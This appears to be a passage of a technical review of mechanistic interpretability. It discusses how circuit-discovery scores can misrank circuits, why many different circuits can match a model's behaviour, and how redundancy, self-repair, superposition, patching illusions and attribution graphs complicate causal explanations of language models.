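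To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that $F$ had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in agreement of at least 0.5 percentage points. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one was the reference circuit. For each pair, they chose a random subset of components and restored the signals that reached them from outside the circuit to their values in the intact run on the same prompt, leaving the other ablations in place. They drew ten subsets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%.

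In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one of these choices reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, a choice at the 5% level was enough. The typical restoration at that level affected one component and 17 connections.

The experiment shows that a few surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original misrankings, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair and had no matched controls. If the same search could reverse correctly ranked pairs just as easily, the 96 reversals might mostly reflect how close the scores were. Geng and colleagues also warn that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would not have computed.

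### How serious are the misrankings?

We should expect some disagreement between $F$ and $Q$ because they measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but gives the wrong answer the higher probability, while a circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.69 but favors the right one. Enough cases like this would count towards a misranking, even though the first circuit is arguably the better description of the model.

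The discovery methods produced 5,316 pairs of circuits for the four published tasks. With resampling, $F$ ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly and misranked 959. In nearly all the rest, the two circuits had equal agreement. The median loss from a misranking was 0.67 percentage points, which on IOI is two answers out of 300. Only 36 pairs, fewer than 1% of the total, had a loss of five points or more.

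Zero ablation did much worse, misranking 32% of pairs among the altered versions of the published circuits, with a median loss of 14 points. But resampling has an advantage in this comparison because $Q$ also uses resampling. The study doesn't establish how the three ablations would compare against a standard that favoured none of them.

The larger limitation is that $Q$ itself measures behaviour under ablation. A circuit that has recovered the mechanism should reproduce the model's answers, but other circuits might too, and Geng and colleagues say that their results do not establish whether a circuit is the true mechanism. In their data, EAP-IG's circuits matched or exceeded the reference circuit's average agreement in all ten InterpBench networks. In one network, they averaged 99.8% and the reference averaged 97.3%. The method returned at least 25 distinct circuits for each network, so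 nearly all of them differed from the reference.

EAP-IG may have found the planted mechanism despite those differences. InterpBench specifies its circuits as components, so Geng and colleagues had to convert them to edges. To preserve the original outputs, they kept every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, which enlarged one reference from 30 edges to 587. A discovered circuit of 587 edges could include all of the original 30 and still differ from the reference by hundreds of edges.

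### Are synthetic networks too tidy to learn from?

The networks in InterpBench are very small transformers that each carry out a single algorithm. Tan and colleagues note that the networks also lack the normalisation layers found in ordinary transformers. None is a recurrent or convolutional policy network. InterpBench is an easy test in these respects, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail in a network where many mechanisms share the same components.

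Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success, since a method that can't find the circuit here won't work on a state-of-the-art language model. This is reasonable if the method fails because the task is hard, but less convincing if the training procedure caused the failure. EAP may have failed because training produced small gradients. In MIB, it was almost as good as the best method on IOI in GPT-2 small.

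The tidiness of the InterpBench networks could also make the scores look more reliable than they are. Among discovered circuits, Geng and colleagues found a misranking rate of 8.7% in these networks under resampling, compared with 18.0% in the pretrained models. They don't attribute the gap to synthetic construction, because the tasks and candidate circuits also differed. The networks are more dependable for showing that a failure is possible. When zero ablation scores an altered circuit above the planted one, an incomplete human analysis can't explain the error, whereas in GPT-2 it could.

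## Is there only one circuit to find?

Each InterpBench network has a planted circuit, so a discovery method has a single right answer to find. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a single answer. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria. If two incompatible explanations both meet them, the researchers can't choose between them by searching better, and need to add a criterion or make a weaker claim.

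A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$y=h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$$

The network computes exclusive or on two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs "yes", meaning $y$ is above 0.5, when exactly one input is 1. Six of the 16 subsets of hidden units give the right output for all four input pairs when the other units output zero. The two smallest have no unit in common. One consists of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which compute "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". The other consists of $h_3$ and $h_4$, which compute "at least one input, but not both". The network runs both at once, and when the output is "yes", each contributes half of $y$.

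Testing other inputs doesn't single out either circuit. Only the first matches the network's output of "yes" for 2 and 0, and only the second matches its output of "no" for 2 and 1. Under the stricter criterion that a circuit must reproduce $y$ itself on the original inputs, only the whole network passes. Whether there is a unique circuit therefore depends on the criterion as well as the network.

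### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated the explanations of small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the first of their two strategies was to find a circuit and then work out its algorithm. This produced several circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The network above also has more than one valid interpretation. Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never on together when each input is 0 or 1, the step that combines them could be "or" or "exclusive or".

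The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. With both strategies, the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. This is probably partly because each extra component doubles the number of subsets of components, while a Boolean function still has only the same few inputs with which to rule them out.

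An exhaustive search in a larger network can still find a unique answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the IOI task, meaning that copying those heads' activations from another sentence usually changes the model's answer to match that sentence. It tests all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and in five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random seed. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other five needed two, and in each of them only one pair among all 144 heads was enough.

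These results concern where a variable is stored, which is only part of a circuit. They also show that networks can behave the same way but use different mechanisms. The same researchers trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

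### One copying task, 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits in a pretrained model mean different mechanisms. In the main task, the input is a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model should predict D. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and drew three samples for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

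Two circuits from the same model shared, on average, 37% to 79% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Circuits for the same band overlapped by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits for different bands. Some edges still appeared for only one band, and an analyst might take them for a mechanism that handles rare or common words.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found for just one band $b$. If $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ is the resulting gain in accuracy on band $b'$, then

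$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_{b\to b'}\text{ over the other conditions}}{\Delta_{b\to b}}$$

The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. About nine in ten of these supposedly specialised edges appeared in only one of the three samples, so they were mostly products of a noisy search.

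Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14% in the largest model.

The researchers also swapped internal states between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did for swaps within a band. But the swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 11 of 12 in one model, when the model may have finished most of the copying. The result therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

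A positive control gives more support. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token told the model whether to copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms this distinct, but they might miss a subtler difference inside a pretrained model.

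### Scoring edges or whole components

The copying study scored circuits in two ways. Edge-level scoring keeps the clean signal only on the circuit's own edges. Source-level scoring keeps it on all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. For example, if an attention head feeds 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those edges, edge-level scoring keeps the clean signal on that edge, while source-level scoring keeps it on all 50.

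Source-level scoring increased the accuracy of the core of edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to 97%. A researcher who saw only the 97% figure would think that this core did nearly the whole task.

Source-level scoring also makes circuits harder to compare. It treats two circuits as identical if their edges come from the same components, so it cannot show whether different edges do different things. The same source-level expansion increased the InterpBench reference circuit from 30 edges to 587.

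### Seven choices, 7,561 results

Mahale (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would produce compatible accounts. Mahale tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, varying the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed, using only options from published implementations.

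Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components took part. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Even when the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, was held fixed, the statements differed in 59.4% of pairs.

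Mahale also measured whether the circuits got the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but about 59.7% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa was 0.015. Mahale presents this as a direct answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail together.

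### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and random sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Search | ACDC, one threshold per model | Gradient scores with six objectives |
| Circuit size | About 3–31% of edges | 0.03–31% of edges |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, above 70M parameters | 51–95%, depending on size |
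| Typical overlap | 37–79% | 4% |

Differences in size explain a good deal of the disagreement between circuits. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit cannot overlap with a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell from 73% to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of matching sizes. The two most common statements may not conflict, since a tiny circuit might keep only the last steps of a mechanism whose earlier steps appear in a larger one.

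Many of the circuits were also poor. About a third had just 10 edges, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will have uncorrelated errors whatever the model does. More than half of the 7,561 results came from comprehensiveness, a metric that measures the damage from removing a circuit and doesn't require the circuit to work alone. The search method may have contributed to the low accuracy, since in the copying study, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's reached at most 15% accuracy in the four larger models.

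Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy was about 95%. The two studies may not disagree on this point. In the copying study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the larger models, but this figure isn't corrected for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82% of examples.

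It is also unclear what a low kappa implies about the intact model. GPT-2 small almost always gets IOI right, so nearly all of a circuit's errors come from the ablation. Two circuits could share the same main computation but fail on different prompts because they lack different supporting edges. These circuits would not be interchangeable, but that wouldn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

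A decisive experiment would apply both kinds of variation to one model and one task. Researchers would keep only circuits of equal size that do the task well under edge-level scoring, and compare their full output distributions as well as their right and wrong answers. If the circuits are versions of one mechanism, they should share a core that does nearly the whole task, and the edges unique to each should help on the others' prompts. Different mechanisms should give results more like those of the two-rule control. Deleting one circuit from the intact model and checking whether another still works would test whether the model contains independent routes.

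Mahale has planned a smaller version of the grid on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the copying study. It keeps the IOI task and the same mixture of settings, so it can show whether the instability appears in another model but cannot identify its cause.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) makes the problem small enough to search completely. Three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never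 had this effect.

Yavuz then tested every subset of each group. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer: 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Such alternatives were more common when the model gave the right answer only a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed on new questions.

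We would expect this because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain many pairs of non-overlapping sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Two disjoint subsets that each flip an answer may therefore contribute to one sum without being separate mechanisms.

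In another experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks without carrying the expected information. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased questions and ten new ones.

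Replacing these neurons' activations with values from other capital questions left the answer unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that they store facts about capitals. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on. In this experiment, getting the same result across questions was a warning sign, because a constant has the same effect whatever the question is about.

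### A flaw in the method or a fact about the network?

Repeated searches may find different circuits because the methods are unreliable. If the edges that vary between runs don't affect the result, the variation comes from the search, and combining several runs should remove much of it. In the copying study, combining circuits from repeated samples improved accuracy by about five percentage points.

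However, consistency alone doesn't prove that a method is better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. Within a task, the component-level circuits were much more consistent than the neuron-level ones, but they also shared most of their parts with circuits for unrelated tasks. Some of their consistency may therefore come from parts that the model uses for almost everything.

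The other reading is that the network really is redundant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for it. The paper extends DiscoGP with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the extended method found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both produced the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%.

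They also argue on theoretical grounds that if each edge adds its own contribution to the output, different sets of edges can have almost the same total. With 20 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1, there are over a million possible sets, and all their totals lie between 0 and 20, so at least two must be within 0.00002 of each other. If the right answer leads by more than that difference, both sets give that answer. This explains why many circuits can match a model's behaviour, but sets of edges that correspond to no separate process in the intact model could also match it.

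Chen and colleagues go further and say that the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation. Their deletion test makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy fell to 46%. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or other edges interfere once the first circuit is gone.

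Chen and colleagues' evidence also does not rule out a common core. Across 20 runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, so Chen and colleagues argue that even these are dispensable, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using all three, it found good circuits only after they split the task into two groups by the order of the names.

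The three-edge circuit runs from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of one attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. Because nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, it must attend equally to every position. It then probably lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. In the intact model, the head mostly attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its score. If this account is correct, the circuit works but is misleading, because it solves the task by a method that the model doesn't use.

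The objective also affects how much redundancy a search finds. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss that rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. With a loss that required matching the full output distribution, the minimum overlap was 34%. Similarly, requiring the exact value of $y$ eliminates the alternatives in the four-unit network at the start of this section. Matching the full distribution is a stricter test, but it may also bring in edges that have nothing to do with choosing the name.

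Both readings can be true of the same model. The copying study distinguishes three possibilities: an unstable search, several equally good subgraphs, and independent pathways. It reports direct evidence for the first two and leaves the third open. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to recover the whole family of minimal circuits, since there may be several. In the four-unit network, this search would return both pairs of units, while a search for a single smallest circuit would return only one pair and miss half of what the network does.

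## Which properties of a network hide or expose its causes?

Redundancy is the simplest way for a network to hide a cause. Take two components, P and Q, that both equal 1 on the clean input and contribute 0 when ablated:

$$y=\min(1,\ P+Q)$$

| Components kept | y |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 |
| Only P | 1 |
| Only Q | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, ablating them one at a time shows no effect, yet each by itself has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Researchers call this structure an OR gate. It made ACDC's result depend on the order of its tests, and a looser version let each of Yavuz's non-overlapping groups of neurons flip the same answer.

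### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of a cause that most interpretability research assumes, which is that the effect would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then by this definition neither rock caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller counts the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption.

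An analyst can look for preempted components by ablating what has already been found and searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely separated the backups from other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three Name Movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

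Overdetermination is harder to search for because ablating one component at a time gives no starting point. The search has to test combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so ablating any one of them has some effect.

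A cheaper approach is to restore components as well as corrupt them. If P and Q both start at 0, restoring either one raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so the redundancy that hid them no longer does. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run a search in each direction and compare the edges that they find:

| Found by corrupting a clean run | Found by restoring a corrupted run | Classified as |
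|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND: every input is needed |
| No | Yes | OR: any input is enough |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER: each input contributes separately |

In GPT-2 small, removing one OR edge had little effect on the output, as the classification predicts. In ACDC circuits for the IOI task, OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as ordinary circuits of the same size, but removing them did more damage to the model, so they left out less of the mechanism. They also varied less between random seeds. For Edge Pruning circuits with 1,000 edges on IOI, the average number of mismatched edges between runs fell by about 90.

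The labels depend on where each search stops. An ADDER edge that narrowly misses the cut-off in one search will look like an AND or OR edge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the same number of edges in both searches. They acknowledge that other arrangements, such as XOR, don't fit the scheme.

Mueller's other problem is that causal dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. As a network:

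$$B=A,\qquad y=1-\max(0,\ A-B)$$

When there is a boulder ($A=1$), the hiker ducks ($B=1$) and survives ($y=1$). Ablating $B$ alone gives $y=0$. Ablating $A$ leaves $y=1$, because without a boulder the hiker doesn't need to duck. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder. A search that keeps only components that affect the output would keep $B$ but omit its cause, $A$.

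Mueller found a gap like this in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a unit for "the next item in a sequence" that had no incoming edges. By tracing what drives that unit instead of what drives the output, Mueller found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of lists of numbers, to detectors of increasing sequences. The search also returned units that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the behaviour. Tracing every local cause would soon make a circuit too large to read.

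### Networks that compensate for damage

Self-repair means that the rest of the network makes up for part of what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then ablated whole layers while language models recalled facts, and found that later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. If nothing else responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. The difference is the repair:

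$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An analyst who relied on the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution by 60%.

Many late heads showed self-repair across a million tokens in Pythia-1B, and in other models of different sizes. The repair was rarely complete, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. So no fixed correction factor can turn an ablation result into the head's true contribution.

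Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. A transformer rescales its residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head with nothing after it but this step,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

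Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

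*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks the repair down further. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL are ablated, the network recovers 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP blocks supply 0.51 of this. The rest comes from the final rescaling and from heads that normally suppress the answer the model is about to give but have less to suppress after the ablation. Compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely also triggered repair, so repair isn't limited to artificial deletions.

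Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating components aren't waiting in reserve. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important signal, from 1 (its clean value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

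A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Suppose a signal adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight with $\gamma_r=-2$ and $\text{own}_r=0$ subtracts 2, leaving a lead of 3. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the lead falls by 3 instead of 5. The counterweight follows the same rule with or without the signal, though it seems to have repaired 2 of the damage.

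Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, which favours a steady response over a backup that switches on at some threshold. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers had chosen the 81 units because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the units are not a random sample.

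Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate of 30%. But Rushing and Nanda tracked one token's logit, while Ahmad and colleagues tracked the logit gap between two sets of answers. That gap is usually much smaller than the logit, so rescaling changes it less.

If this account holds more widely, a circuit with only the parts that help the right answer leaves out components that are active in the intact network. The account would also change how an analyst should describe a backup head, which may have been opposing the answer all along.

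### More concepts than neurons

So far the components themselves have been easy to name. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way:

$$d_1=(1,\ 0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

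A later component can read the first concept by taking the first neuron's value and treating negative numbers as zero. When only the second concept is present, that neuron has a value of −0.5, so the reading is correctly 0. When the first two concepts are present together, the reading is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But zeroing the first neuron erases the first concept and distorts the other two, so ablating it doesn't isolate the effect of any one concept.

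Analysts respond by choosing different units to study. Attention heads are few and easy to patch, but one head may do several jobs. Neurons are smaller units, and learned features are meant to recover the overlapping directions. Some newer methods instead split the network's weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any input.

The choice of units can make the same mechanism look compact or scattered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares units for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the coordinates of those blocks' outputs. Unlike the output coordinates, each neuron has its own nonlinear step, which encourages the network's concepts to line up with neurons.

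### When a patched direction wakes a dormant route

An analyst who suspects that a concept occupies a direction can search for one directly, by training a direction until swapping the activation along it changes the output as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a search can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't use. Consider

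$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and only $h_3$ carries it. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero. Let the original input be 1 and the other input 3. Swapping $h_3$ gives the correct output, $y=3$. Swapping along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally gives the same output. The inputs differ by 2 along $h_1$ and by 0 along $h_2$, so this swap adds 1 to each, and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The variation in $h_1$ has changed $h_2$ and activated a route that is inactive on every real input.

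One can check for this by dropping the part of the direction that does not affect later components. In this example, only $h_2$ remains, and it is 0 on both inputs, so the swap does nothing. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks that seemed to control the IOI task but lost most of its effect under this check. MLP blocks are prone to this problem because they have more neurons than output coordinates, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on the output.

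In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The objection to the definition is reasonable, because a real signal spread over many neurons will often have some part that later layers ignore. Finding such a part therefore does not discredit a direction. If the patch's effect vanishes without that part, the problem is more serious, because the intact network then cannot be using the direction in the way the patch did. Like the flexible alignment maps discussed earlier, a trained direction needs more evidence than a successful swap on the inputs used to find it.

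### Attribution graphs and the model they describe

Dictionary learning looks for many directions at once, without being told which concepts to find. It trains a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x=\sum_i w_i d_i+\varepsilon$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned feature, $w_i$ is its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the features don't explain. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied this decomposition to a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some features in the early layers indicated that the latest move was on a particular square, and many in the middle layers described the state of the board.

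They also traced connections between features without patching, by freezing the nonlinear steps at their values on one input. The rest of the calculation is then a sum that can be split among its sources. Take a neuron $y=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-1)$ with both inputs at 1. It is on, so the frozen version is $y=x_1+x_2-1$, and each input contributes 1. This correctly predicts that removing either input alone gives 0. But it predicts −1 if both are removed, while the real neuron gives 0, because the frozen version holds only near the original input.

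Attribution graphs extend this idea to large language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a model that replaces the MLP blocks with learned features. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add the error terms back, so the replacement gives the same output as the original. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest links as a graph.

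The exact match on one prompt doesn't mean that the replacement works like the original, because the error terms fill in whatever the features miss without explaining it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the features can miss. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was extrapolated from general scaling trends and applies to the sparse autoencoders of 2024. A circuit made of learned features needs such substitutions at many layers.

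Holding attention fixed in an attribution graph also hides part of the mechanism. On the IOI task, such a graph could show the Name Movers copying "Mary" to the output but not how the S-Inhibition heads steered them to that name, which is the main step in solving the task. He and colleagues handle attention separately by dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one from each position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that later work on attribution graphs has made progress on attention too, but the results are rarely simple because the same computation is spread over many heads. It also notes that circuits built on learned features may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanism. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a set of hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model.

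### Are neurons good enough after all?

Researchers have returned to neurons because, unlike learned features, they don't require replacing parts of the model and leave no error term. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* still uses a locally linear copy of the model to score neurons, but it tests the resulting circuits in the original model. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so these circuits were as small as those built from learned features. Their connections were less compact, since a circuit drawn from the top 1,000 neurons needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

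The same study traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. This is direct evidence that the groups play these roles, but most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained.

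*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader case that neurons can be interpreted. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

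In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as "one job".

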